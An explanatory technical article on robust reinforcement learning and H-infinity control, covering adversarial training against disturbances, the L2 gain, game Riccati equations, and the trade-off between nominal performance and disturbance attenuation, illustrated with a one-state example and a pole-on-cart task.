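# Ratio objectives in robust reinforcement learning and control: trading nominal performance against disturbance attenuation

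## Why is it hard to train a controller against the worst disturbance?

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep a machine working when conditions differ from the designer's model, such as in a gust of wind or with a worn joint or a heavier load. Robust reinforcement learning has the same goal, but its controllers are learned by trial and error. Preparing for the worst disturbances tends to make a controller cautious in ordinary conditions, so both fields have looked for a sensible way to balance robustness against ordinary performance. One option is to use the ratio of the controller's cost, which measures how poorly it performs, to the size of the disturbances that hit it. Control theorists have minimised the worst case of such a ratio since the 1980s, in what is called H-infinity control. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a ratio of this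 kind as the training objective of a reinforcement learning method.

### Learning to balance a pole

A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a motor drives the cart left or right along a short rail. Occasionally, something pushes the pole sideways. The cart and pole together are the system. Its state is the list of numbers that matter for what happens next: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. In Lee and Lee's simulation, the controller reads the state 25 times a second and sends the motor a command, called the action. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, here a neural network. A disturbance, written w, is any input to the system that the controller does not choose, such as the sideways push.

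The stage cost puts a price on each moment. Lee and Lee use θ² + 0.1x² + 0.001a², where θ is the pole's angle from vertical in radians, x the cart's distance from the centre in metres and a the action. A lean of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, therefore costs roughly as much as standing 0.3 metres off centre, and motor effort is nearly free. Adding up the stage costs over time, with each later step counting a little less, gives the discounted cost:

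J1 = E[c(1) + γc(2) + γ²c(3) + …]

Here E is the average over chance and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99 a cost 100 steps ahead, or four seconds, counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Many papers speak of reward to maximise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Nominal performance is the cost the controller incurs on the intended system when nobody disturbs it. (Linear control theory uses the average cost under ordinary random noise instead.)

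Lee and Lee build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) for tasks with continuous actions, such as motor forces. DDPG trains two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training reduces the mismatch between this estimate and the cost of the current step plus γ times the estimate for the next step. The actor is the policy. Trying every possible force at every step would take far too long, as OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains, so DDPG calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. The actor learns only from the critic's slope with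 respect to the action, which matters a good deal once an opponent is added.

Two devices stabilize this training. A replay buffer stores past experience, and the algorithm trains on random samples from it because consecutive moments are too similar to make good training data. Target networks, which are slowly updated copies of both networks, supply the next-step estimates so that the critic's target does not shift with each of its own updates. Lillicrap and colleagues solved more than 20 simulated tasks this way, including swinging a pole up on a cart, and found that learning went very poorly in many of them without target networks. This type of learning therefore needs help to stay stable even when there is no adversary.

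### Varying the simulator, or adding an opponent

A policy trained in one simulator fits that simulator, so it often performs worse on a real machine. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment. It sorts methods for achieving robustness by where the variation occurs: in the system's dynamics, an outside force, the controller's actions or its observations.

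Domain randomisation varies the dynamics during training. For the pole on the cart, the designer would draw a new pole mass and cart mass at the start of every episode and train one policy to handle them all. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) did this for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They randomised 95 quantities, including link masses, joint damping, friction, table height and the delay between actions, and trained the policy to maximise its average result over the distribution. The policy was trained only in simulation, yet it performed about as well on the physical robot as in simulation.

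The method is simple, but someone has to choose the randomization ranges. In a later pushing experiment in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), none of the ten policies trained on a fixed wide range learned any meaningful behaviour. Less excessive ranges also harm performance. *PIN-WM* (2025) attributes conservative, worse-performing policies to uniform sampling over a space much larger than the real one.

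Random disturbances can also miss the worst case. Independent random pushes on a pole largely cancel out, while an adversary can keep pushing it in one direction until it falls. In the driving simulator used in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a trained adversary forced the car into a wall, but random perturbations could not, because causing a crash takes many deliberate steps in the same direction.

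In adversarial training, a second policy, the adversary, picks the disturbances. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). They argue that a modelling error acts on a machine much as an extra force would. Unexpected friction, for instance, is a force against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force should therefore also withstand a wrong model. They also argue that a policy with a good average result may still fail in a large share of unfamiliar environments, so they use the adversary to find the worst cases and focus training on them.

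At each time step both policies see the same state. The controller chooses an action, the adversary chooses a force, the system moves, and the controller receives a reward while the adversary receives its negative. This makes the contest a zero-sum game. In terms of cost, the controller minimises J1 and the adversary maximises it, which is the minimax objective:

min over controllers, max over adversaries, of J1

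Solving such a game exactly is infeasible for all but small systems, so RARL alternates between training the controller and training the adversary. Both networks start with random parameters. The algorithm freezes the adversary, runs episodes and improves the controller for a set number of rounds. It then freezes the controller, improves the adversary on new episodes, and repeats both steps. If the adversary stayed frozen, the controller could overfit to that adversary's particular disturbances. The scheme remains in use, for instance in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

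The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. In the pole and cart task, the adversary applies a force to the middle of the pole. When the cart was at rest and the pole was tilted, it learned to push the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it learned to push in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up even more and risk leaving its track. Pushing backwards, the naive choice, would have been weaker because the controller could simply brake.

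Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy outscored the best conventional one on a simulated running robot (5,444 against 5,093 points) and a walking one (5,854 against 5,418). It scored slightly lower on a hopping robot and a swimming one, and both methods reached the full 1,000 on the pole. RARL policies were also more robust to changes in mass or friction. On the hopper, the results varied much less from run to run, and Pinto and colleagues list better training stability among the method's benefits. *Keep on Going* (2025) compares adversarial training with randomisation more directly, on humanoid robots. It gave both methods the same kinds and sizes of perturbation, and adversarial training produced the more robust movement.

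### How the adversary gets too strong

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the experience collected during training and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the controller from doing its task. The minimax objective rewards the adversary for becoming that strong.

A system whose state is a single number shows why. Let the state x follow x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where u is the controller's action and w is the adversary's push. The controller uses the rule u = −Kx with K = 0.5 and receives a penalty of x² + u² at each step. If the adversary applies the same push w at every step, x settles at 2w, where the controller's action of −w exactly cancels the push. The penalty per step is then (2w)² + w² = 5w², so a push of 1 gives a penalty of 5 and a push of 10 gives 500. The adversary raises the penalty just by pushing harder, without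 finding any weakness in the controller. Other values of K change the factor 5, but the penalty still grows without limit. Every controller therefore has an infinite worst case, and the objective cannot be used to distinguish good controllers from bad ones. Lee and Lee make the same complaint about unregulated adversaries in general.

RARL does limit the force, so its costs stay finite, but the limit doesn't discourage the adversary from using full force. In the one-number system, the adversary's best plan is to push as hard as allowed at every step, because the cost is a convex function of the pushes and is therefore largest at the extremes. A badly chosen limit would still do little harm there. If the system starts from rest, doubling the limit quadruples every controller's worst cost, so their ranking stays the same. The choice of limit matters more for a pole on a cart, because the rail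 ends, the motor has a maximum force, and a strong enough push makes the pole fall whatever the controller does.

At that point the actor has almost nothing to learn from, because if every available action leads to a fall, the critic's estimate barely depends on the action and its slope is close to zero. Meanwhile, the replay buffer fills with falls. Evidence for this comes from a related setting, where the adversary distorts what the controller observes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) attributes a loss of performance to strong adversaries present before the policy had learned any sensible behaviour, which probably trapped it in poor local solutions. Raising the adversary's strength gradually gave stable learning from every random start.

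It also takes less skill to knock a pole over than to keep it up, and Lee and Lee, reviewing earlier work, say that the adversary often converges before the controller does. A force limit that a fully trained controller could handle may still be too high for one early in training.

The game is hard to solve even when the players are well matched. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) point out that the alternating scheme is not guaranteed to converge, and they cite earlier findings of instability in basic linear problems with quadratic costs. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still gives these problems as a reason to look for new methods.

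It is less clear how often an overpowering adversary disrupts training in practice. Pinto and colleagues saw training become steadier with forces they had chosen themselves. In Lee and Lee's own tests on a single pole, RARL reached a nominal cost of 0.59, slightly below the 0.61 of plain DDPG. The risk seems to depend on the task and the force limit.

### Ways to hold the adversary back

The simplest remedy is RARL's own, a cap on the force, and it leaves the designer to guess the right cap.

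A second approach is to strengthen the adversary as the controller improves. Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make its actions more purposeful, at a pace that follows the controller's progress. This outperformed RARL on simulated movement and navigation tasks. Pace also mattered in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), where making perturbations more frequent on a fixed schedule reduced nominal performance, and tying their frequency to the policy's results made the drop smaller. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that difficulty, including pushes, should not increase so quickly that the policy stops getting useful signals.

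In action-robust training, the adversary can interfere only with the motor command. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two forms. In one, the adversary's action w replaces the controller's action a with probability α, like an occasional sudden shove. In the other, the system executes the blend (1 − α)a + αw at every step, like a steady opposing force such as the drag of extra weight. In both, α caps the adversary's influence, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. For the replacement form, Tessler and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the game, a guarantee RARL lacks. Their trained policies often did better even with no perturbation. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary instead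 adds a bounded perturbation to the action. In Lee and Lee's view, all these methods are weak against persistent outside forces such as wind, because an adversary confined to the motor command cannot push the pole directly.

The remaining two remedies come from control theory. A penalty subtracts a multiple of the disturbance's energy from the adversary's score, which discourages large disturbances, but someone must choose the multiple. A constraint requires the cost to stay below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's energy. Lee and Lee object that such constraints add computation and need delicate tuning.

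The proposed ratio objective scores the adversary by the cost it causes per unit of disturbance energy. In the one-number system, steady pushes of 1, 2 and 10 would then all score 5, and the adversary could raise its score only by timing its pushes better. The remaining questions are whether such a ratio is a sound objective, whether controllers trained on it work better, and whether it makes training more stable.

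## How does control theory measure disturbance attenuation?

With K = 0.5, the scalar system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) has a cost of 5 per unit of squared disturbance when the disturbance is constant. This ratio depends on the pattern of the disturbance, so control theorists judge the controller by the largest ratio that any pattern can produce.

### Gain as a largest ratio

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time, so a push of 2 that lasts three steps has an energy of 12. The size of a signal w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of its energy. The designer chooses an output z, a list of the quantities to keep small, weighted so that the energy of z equals the total cost. In the one-number system, z is the pair (x, u) because the stage cost is x² + u². For Lee and Lee's pole on a cart, z would consist of θ, 0.32x and 0.032a. The classical theory has no discount factor,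 so a cost counts the same whenever it occurs.

The L2 gain is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size when the system starts from rest:

gain = sup ‖z‖ / ‖w‖, over all disturbances w of finite, nonzero energy

Here sup is the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. It replaces the maximum because sometimes no disturbance reaches that bound. The squared gain is the supremum of cost divided by disturbance energy.

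The one-number system with K = 0.5 shows why the supremum is needed. If a push lasts a single step, the ratio of total cost to disturbance energy is 1.67, counting the cost until the state has died away. The ratio is 4.33 for a steady push over ten steps and 4.93 over a hundred. It approaches 5 without reaching it, so the squared gain is 5 and the gain is √5, about 2.24. If the push instead changes direction at every step, the ratio settles near 0.56. The ratio measured under one particular controller and adversary (the fixed-policy ratio) is therefore only a lower bound on the largest ratio over all disturbances (the worst-case ratio), and can be far below it.

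### The peak of the frequency response

For linear systems, the gain can be found more quickly from the frequency response, which shows how much the system amplifies waves of each frequency. Any disturbance of finite energy is a mixture of such waves, and a linear system changes only the strength and timing of each one. The energies of the waves add up, so the worst disturbance puts all its energy at the frequency that the system amplifies most. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, describes this disturbance as a pure wave at the peak of the frequency response. The height of that peak is the H-infinity norm, which equals the L2 gain. With several inputs and outputs, the amplification at each frequency is the largest singular value of the frequency-response matrix, meaning the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

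In the one-number system, a wave of frequency ω, in radians per step, has its energy multiplied by

(1 + K²) / (1 + (1 − K)² − 2(1 − K) cos ω)

For K between 0 and 1 the denominator is smallest at ω = 0, where it equals K². A wave of frequency zero is a constant push, so a constant push is the worst disturbance and

squared gain = 1 + 1/K²

The squared gain is 3.618 at K = 0.618, the value of K that minimises the average cost under random noise, and 2 at K = 1. Above K = 1 the controller overshoots, the worst push changes direction at every step, and the squared gain becomes (1 + K²)/(2 − K)², which is 3.8 at K = 1.2. The smallest attainable squared gain is therefore 2.

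At K = 1 the controller cancels the whole state at each step, leaving x(t+1) = w(t). Each disturbance then adds twice its square to the cost, regardless of timing. The frequency response is flat, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing a particular frequency. The squared gain is smallest at K = 1, but it has a kink there, with slope −2 just below and 6 just above. Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, point out that the norm can be nondifferentiable at important points, including the optimum.

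### Why engineers turned to the worst case

Optimal control in the 1960s mostly meant solving the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which is to minimise the average penalty for a linear system under random noise. When the controller sees the full state, the optimal design is guaranteed to tolerate some error in the strength of the motor. Nobody had established whether any such guarantee existed for a controller that has to estimate the state from noisy measurements until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none does. It gave an example with two state variables in which an arbitrarily small error in motor strength can make the optimal controller unstable. A controller that is optimal on average for its model can therefore fail on a machine that differs slightly from that model.

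Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed judging feedback by its gain, meaning its largest amplification over a set of possible disturbances, with weights on the frequencies that matter most. Average-case methods assume that the designer knows how the disturbance's power is spread over frequencies, but in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for instance, it may be any one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and treating it as a single broad-band signal misrepresents the problem. Gains are also easy to combine, since two systems in series have a gain no larger than the product of their gains, whereas the average-case measure has no equally convenient rule.

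### From a ratio to a game

A ratio is awkward to optimise over time, because every push changes both the numerator and the denominator. The standard way round this is to fix an attenuation level η and ask only whether the ratio always stays at or below η²:

cost / disturbance energy ≤ η², for every nonzero disturbance, from rest

The energy is positive, so multiplying both sides by it changes nothing:

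cost − η² × disturbance energy ≤ 0, for every disturbance, from rest

The left-hand side is a sum over time steps, and it can serve as the adversary's score in a game. The adversary gains the cost it causes and loses η² for each unit of energy it uses. This is the penalty method for limiting an overpowering adversary, with η² as the penalty weight.

Suppose K = 0.5 in the one-number system. At a penalty weight of 5 or more, the penalty on any push is at least as large as the gain from it, so the adversary does best by doing nothing and scores zero. At a weight of 4.9, a long steady push gives a positive score. Doubling the push quadruples both the penalty and the gain, and therefore the score, so the adversary can make its score as large as it likes. From rest, then, the best score against a fixed linear controller is either zero or infinite. The game tests whether the controller attains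 the level η, but doesn't measure the margin by which it does so.

In reinforcement learning, *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) turns the ratio into the same penalised game and trains both players with neural networks. Lee and Lee note that the game's equilibrium is known to solve the attenuation problem only under special conditions, such as when the system is linear.

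### Checking every disturbance at once

There are infinitely many disturbances, so nobody can verify a gain by trying them all. A storage function does the job instead. It is a function V(x) of the state that is never negative, is zero at rest, and satisfies the dissipation inequality at every step, for every state and every push:

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ η² w(t)² − z(t)²

The name comes from an analogy with physical energy. A disturbance supplies η²w², the system pays out z² as cost, and what is stored can grow by no more than the difference. Adding up the inequality over time cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves

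cost ≤ η² × disturbance energy + V(x(0))

When the system starts from rest, V(x(0)) is zero and the inequality is the required bound. *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control* (van der Schaft, 1992) builds the continuous-time nonlinear version of the theory on this inequality.

For the one-number system with K = 0.5, take V(x) = 2.5x². Working out the squares gives

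x² + u² + V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = 5w² − 0.625(x − 2w)²

The last term can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality holds with η² = 5 for any sequence of pushes, and there is no need to search over disturbances. The last term vanishes only when x = 2w, which is where the state settles under a constant push, so a constant push is the worst disturbance.

The term V(x(0)) matters whenever the system does not start from rest. Starting at x = 1 with K = 0.5, the controller incurs a cost of 1.67 even without a disturbance. The ratio of that cost to the disturbance energy grows without bound as the disturbance shrinks. The storage function accounts for the initial cost separately, with an allowance of 2.5 in this case. Definitions of attenuation for nonlinear systems often include such an allowance, as *H∞ Inverse Optimal Attitude Tracking on the Special Orthogonal Group SO(3)* (2021) does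 for controlling the orientation of a rotating body. Lee and Lee's 2025 definition draws the initial state at random and has no allowance. Taken literally, its largest ratio is infinite unless the system starts with zero output, which is a difficulty for reinforcement learning because episodes commonly start away from rest.

Many storage functions may prove the same bound. The smallest is the available storage, which van der Schaft defines (up to a factor of one half) as the largest net score an adversary could collect starting from x. In the game, this is the value to the adversary of starting with the system already disturbed. For nonlinear systems, finding V means solving a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential inequality. A system with a finite gain need not have a smooth storage function, so failing to find one does not show that the gain is too large.

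Van der Schaft proved that if a nonlinear system has a gain of at most η, its linear approximation around the resting point does too. For a pole on a cart, the gain of the linear model near upright is therefore a lower bound on the true gain. He also showed that, roughly speaking, a solution of the linear design problem gives a solution of the nonlinear one close to the resting point, though not for large swings.

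### Finding the best controller

A storage function checks a controller that someone has already chosen. To find the best one, let the value of the game from state x be Px², for some number P still to be found. At each step the controller picks u to minimise, and the adversary picks w to maximise,

x² + u² − η²w² + P(x + u + w)²

Write y for the next state, x + u + w. Setting the derivatives to zero gives u = −Py and w = Py/η². Each player reacts to the state they will jointly produce, in opposite directions. Putting both choices back into y = x + u + w gives y = x/(1 + (1 − 1/η²)P). The value of the whole expression must again be Px², which requires

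P = 1 + P/(1 + (1 − 1/η²)P)

This is the game Riccati equation for the one-number system. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) gives the general matrix form. In the factor 1 − 1/η², the 1 comes from the controller and the −1/η² from the adversary. As η goes to infinity, the penalty on disturbances becomes infinite, which removes the adversary and leaves P = 1 + P/(1 + P), the equation of ordinary average-case control. Its solution is P = 1.618. The controller's gain is K = P − 1, which gives the average-case optimum K = 0.618 again.

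The solution must also satisfy P < η². Each unit of squared push subtracts η² from the adversary's objective and adds P through the value of the next state. If P were larger than η², every push would produce a net gain for the adversary, and it would push without limit. The table lists the controllers the equation gives at several levels, with the squared gain each one actually achieves.

| Required level η² | P | Controller K | Squared gain achieved |
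|---|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 1.618 | 0.618 | 3.618 |
| 10 | 1.667 | 0.667 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 1.725 | 0.725 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 2.48 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At η² = 2 the equation becomes P = 1 + P/(1 + P/2). Its solution is P = 2, since 1 + 2/2 = 2, so P exactly equals η². At η² = 1.5 the equation gives P = 2.30, well above η², and no controller attains that level. This confirms the frequency-response result that K = 1, with a squared gain of 2, is the best possible. At larger values of η², the controller's squared gain is below η², so the η² a designer enters is only an upper bound on the squared gain.

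For larger systems, the designer likewise chooses η, tests whether the Riccati equation has a suitable solution, lowers η if it does or raises it if it doesn't, and repeats. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle et al., 1989) made this practical for controllers that receive only some noisy measurements. Earlier methods required several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. The 1989 solution uses two, one for controlling the state and one for estimating it. A controller with a gain below η exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below η². If the controller measures the full state, one equation is enough. Unlike average-case design, the method still requires a search over η.

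Doyle and colleagues treat the game mostly as a helpful analogy. Başar and Bernhard put it at the centre of their 1991 book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, and Lee and Lee's work follows that line. The same Riccati equation appears in newer settings. In Kim and Yang's *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (2021), the adversary distorts the probability distribution of the noise, with a penalty for how far the distribution moves from recorded data. The penalty weight takes the place of η² in the Riccati equation and must also exceed a threshold. *A Riccati Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the link between a gain bound and a solvable Riccati equation to random systems with infinitely many state variables. Nonlinear systems usually have no such convenient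 equation, and *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) describes finding the smallest attainable η as a challenging problem in its own right.

### Why the size of the adversary's budget drops out

Instead of charging the adversary for energy, a designer could give it a fixed total budget. As with a cap on the force, the size of the budget does not change which controller is best for a linear system starting from rest, as Guo and Hu show in their appendix. Cost and energy grow by the same factor when a disturbance is scaled up, so the worst cost under an energy budget E is

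E × (squared gain of the controller)

In the one-number system, K = 1 is therefore the best choice whether the adversary has an energy of 0.01 or 10,000. A ratio is appealing largely because the designer does not have to guess the adversary's energy.

The argument assumes that the system starts from rest. Karapetyan and colleagues treat nonzero starts, where the right η is the one at which the worst disturbance uses exactly the available energy. For the one-number system starting at x = 1, their equations give K = 0.667 when the available energy is about 0.005 and K = 0.823 when it is about 0.09. K approaches 1 as the available energy approaches one third. When little energy is available, the disturbance can add little to a cost that comes mainly from the initial state, so the best controller stays close to the average-case one.

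In a linear system, the worst ratio is the same however much energy the adversary has. For a pole on a cart with a limited rail and motor, the ratio changes with that energy, so the designer again has to choose an energy budget for the adversary.

### What a small gain guarantees

The bound holds for every disturbance of finite energy, including ones the designer didn't anticipate, which testing against a particular adversary cannot guarantee. If the one-number system starts from rest, disturbances with a total energy of 10 produce a cost of at most 50 when K = 0.5 and at most 20 when K = 1.

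A small gain also protects against errors in the model. Suppose the model error acts on the output z and feeds the result back into the system as an extra disturbance w. Each trip around this loop multiplies the signal by at most η through the controlled system and by at most the error's gain on the way back. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the signal shrinks on every trip and the loop is stable, a result known as the small-gain theorem. The theorem makes precise the argument of Pinto and colleagues that a modelling error acts much like an extra force, and it gives a limit on the size of the error below which stability is guaranteed.

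For example, suppose the model multiplies the state by 1 at each step, but the true system multiplies it by 1 + δ. The error acts as a disturbance w = δx, and the theorem guarantees stability if |δ| < K. The controller with K = 1 is therefore guaranteed to tolerate errors twice as large as the one with K = 0.5. Solving the true system directly shows that it is stable for δ between K − 2 and K, so the theorem's upper limit is exact. Its lower limit is stricter than necessary for K = 0.5, because the theorem guarantees stability only for δ above −0.5, while the system is stable for any δ between −1.5 and 0.5.

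The theorem is pessimistic here because it covers every error of a given size, including errors that vary over time or have memory, while the error here is a constant. Kwakernaak calls this problem conservativeness and considers it a serious handicap when the uncertainty comes from a single parameter. A bound wide enough for that parameter also admits many errors that could never occur, and the design may fail the test because of them.

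The guarantee does not cover a model error with a gain above 1/η, or a disturbance that enters where the model has no input for one, such as a faulty sensor in a design that assumed perfect measurements. The result also depends on what the designer includes in z. Kwakernaak gives the example of a machine that is stable on its own and stays stable under every expected model error. If robust stability is the only goal, the optimal controller for this machine does nothing. The norm also measures only the peak gain, so two controllers with the same peak may differ greatly at the frequencies where most disturbances occur. Designers compensate by weighting the frequencies they care about, but choosing the weights brings back some of the guesswork.

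A small gain doesn't imply good nominal performance either. In the one-number system, K = 1 has the lowest gain, but K = 0.618 performs better on average under random noise.

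## What does attenuation cost in nominal performance, and which criteria reduce the loss?

In the one-number system, K determines both the nominal cost and the squared gain. Suppose the disturbance is random noise with variance 1, independent from step to step. The variance of the state then settles at 1/(K(2 − K)), and the average cost per step is

nominal cost = (1 + K²) / (K(2 − K))

Raising K from 0.618 to 1 increases the nominal cost by 24%, from 1.618 to 2, and cuts the squared gain by 45%. Values of K outside this range are worse on both measures.

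### The trade-off curve

| K | Nominal cost | Squared gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.637 | 3.04 |
| 0.816 | 1.725 | 2.50 |
| 0.884 | 1.806 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first improvements in attenuation raise the nominal cost much less than the last ones. Moving from K = 0.618 to 0.7 lowers the squared gain by 16% and raises the nominal cost by only 1.2%, while moving from 0.9 to 1 lowers the squared gain by 11% and raises the nominal cost by 9%. This is because the nominal cost is flat around its minimum, where the squared gain is already falling steeply.

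Suppose the designer needs a squared gain of at most 2.5. Solving the game Riccati equation with η² = 2.5 gives the minimax controller K = 0.884, which has a nominal cost of 1.806 and a squared gain of 2.28, below the limit. The constant K that meets the requirement at the lowest nominal cost is 0.816, with a cost of 1.725. The lowest possible cost without this requirement is 1.618, so the minimax controller adds 0.188 and K = 0.816 adds 0.107.

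When K is a single number, the designer can easily fix this by entering a looser level, about 3.07, into the Riccati equation and checking that the resulting gain is small enough. In a larger system K is a matrix, many different matrices satisfy the same bound, and loosening η does not necessarily lead to the one with the best nominal performance.

### Minimising average cost under a gain bound

Mixed H2/H-infinity control minimises the average cost under random noise (the H2 criterion) while keeping the H-infinity norm below a chosen level. *LQG control with an H-infinity performance bound* (Bernstein and Haddad, 1989) solves a version of this problem with three coupled Riccati equations. *Mixed-norm H2/H∞ regulation and estimation* (Haddad, Bernstein and Mustafa, 1991) extends the approach to discrete-time systems.

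The method replaces the equation for the average cost with a stricter one. For the one-number system with a fixed K, the exact nominal cost p satisfies

p = (1 − K)²p + 1 + K²

The replacement is

p = (1 − K)²p × η²/(η² − p) + 1 + K²

The new factor is greater than 1, so the solution is at least as large as the true cost. A suitable solution also guarantees that the gain is at most η. Minimising p over K therefore produces a controller that meets the gain bound, along with an upper limit on its nominal cost.

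This upper limit can be loose. For η² = 2.5, the acceptable controller with the lowest true cost is K = 0.816. Its true cost is 1.725, but its upper limit is 2.041. The minimax controller, K = 0.884, has a true cost of 1.806 and an upper limit of 1.884. Minimising the upper limit therefore selects the minimax controller again, with no reduction in true cost. Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their design is suboptimal in both the H2 and the H-infinity sense.

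When the controller measures the full state, the equation for K does not involve the noise statistics. The noise affects the design only when the controller measures only part of the state, because a second equation, coupled to the first, then describes how the noise spreads through the system. Some learning methods have the same goal and use gradient steps that lower the average cost while staying within the gain bound.

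### Computing the whole curve for a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust MDP allows a set of possible transition probabilities or rewards instead of a single estimate. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the standard objective for robust MDPs as maximising the worst expected return over that set.

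Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this treats the best estimate as just another member of the set, although it may well be close to the truth. The resulting policy can be mediocre under every model. They maximise a weighted sum instead:

λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return

At λ = 1 the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 0 it is the standard robust problem. The algorithm solves it for every λ between 0 and 1, so the designer can pick a point on the whole trade-off curve instead of guessing λ.

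This method works when only the rewards are uncertain. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, which lets a linear program include both the nominal and the worst-case return. The best solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. As λ changes, the best corner stays the same for a while and then switches to a neighbouring one, so the algorithm only has to move from corner to corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially in theory, though Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice.

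The test problem is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears, with running costs known only to within a range. The nominally optimal policy has a nominal cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of 29.3, compared with 18.8 and 25.7 for the fully robust policy. Full robustness therefore raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%, which is a worse trade-off than in the scalar system.

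Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder, as Xu and Mannor show with a small example. At a junction, a decision maker chooses between a safe action worth 5 in both models and a risky one worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. With λ equal to one half, the nominal and worst-case values count equally. There are two routes to the junction. On the first, both models lead to the junction, and the risky action is better because it scores 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10. On the second, the nominal model bypasses the junction and yields 10 whatever the plan, so only the worst-case value of the action matters, and the safe action is better by 5 to 4.

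The best action at the junction thus depends on how the decision maker got there, so a policy that uses only the current state cannot be optimal, and the usual step-by-step methods of reinforcement learning no longer apply. This is the relevant case for a pole on a cart, because disturbances that change a machine's motion also change its transitions. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) include a discussion of the link between robust MDPs and problems with several objectives.

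### Excess cost over a clairvoyant controller

H-infinity control judges a controller by its cost under the worst disturbance, even if no controller could have done much better. Regret-optimal control subtracts the part of the cost that was unavoidable. The benchmark is a clairvoyant controller, which knows all past and future disturbances and chooses the cheapest possible sequence of actions. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) gives a proof that no stabilising controller can beat it on any disturbance of finite energy. The criterion to minimise is

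regret = sup over w of (controller's cost − clairvoyant cost) / disturbance energy

*Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (2021) describes regret as the worst-case gain from disturbance energy to excess cost, a ratio that differs from the one in H-infinity control only in its numerator.

In the one-number system, a clairvoyant controller facing a constant push of 1 applies −1 from the start, which keeps the state at zero at a cost of 1 per step. If the push alternates between 1 and −1, the pushes largely cancel, so the clairvoyant controller barely intervenes and its cost is only 0.2 per step. The controller with K = 1 has a cost of 2 per step in both cases, so its excess is 1 under the constant push and 1.8 under the alternating one. The excess of 1.8 does not affect H-infinity control, because a cost of 2 under an alternating push does not raise the peak.

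In regret-optimal control, a controller's excess cost over the clairvoyant controller equals the energy of the difference between their actions, plus the energy of that difference's effect on the weighted state. Minimising regret therefore means imitating the clairvoyant controller as closely as possible without knowing the future. This approximation is a Nehari problem, so regret-optimal control has a known exact solution. Sabag, Lale and Hassibi (2022) point out in *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* that H-infinity control has no such explicit solution in general.

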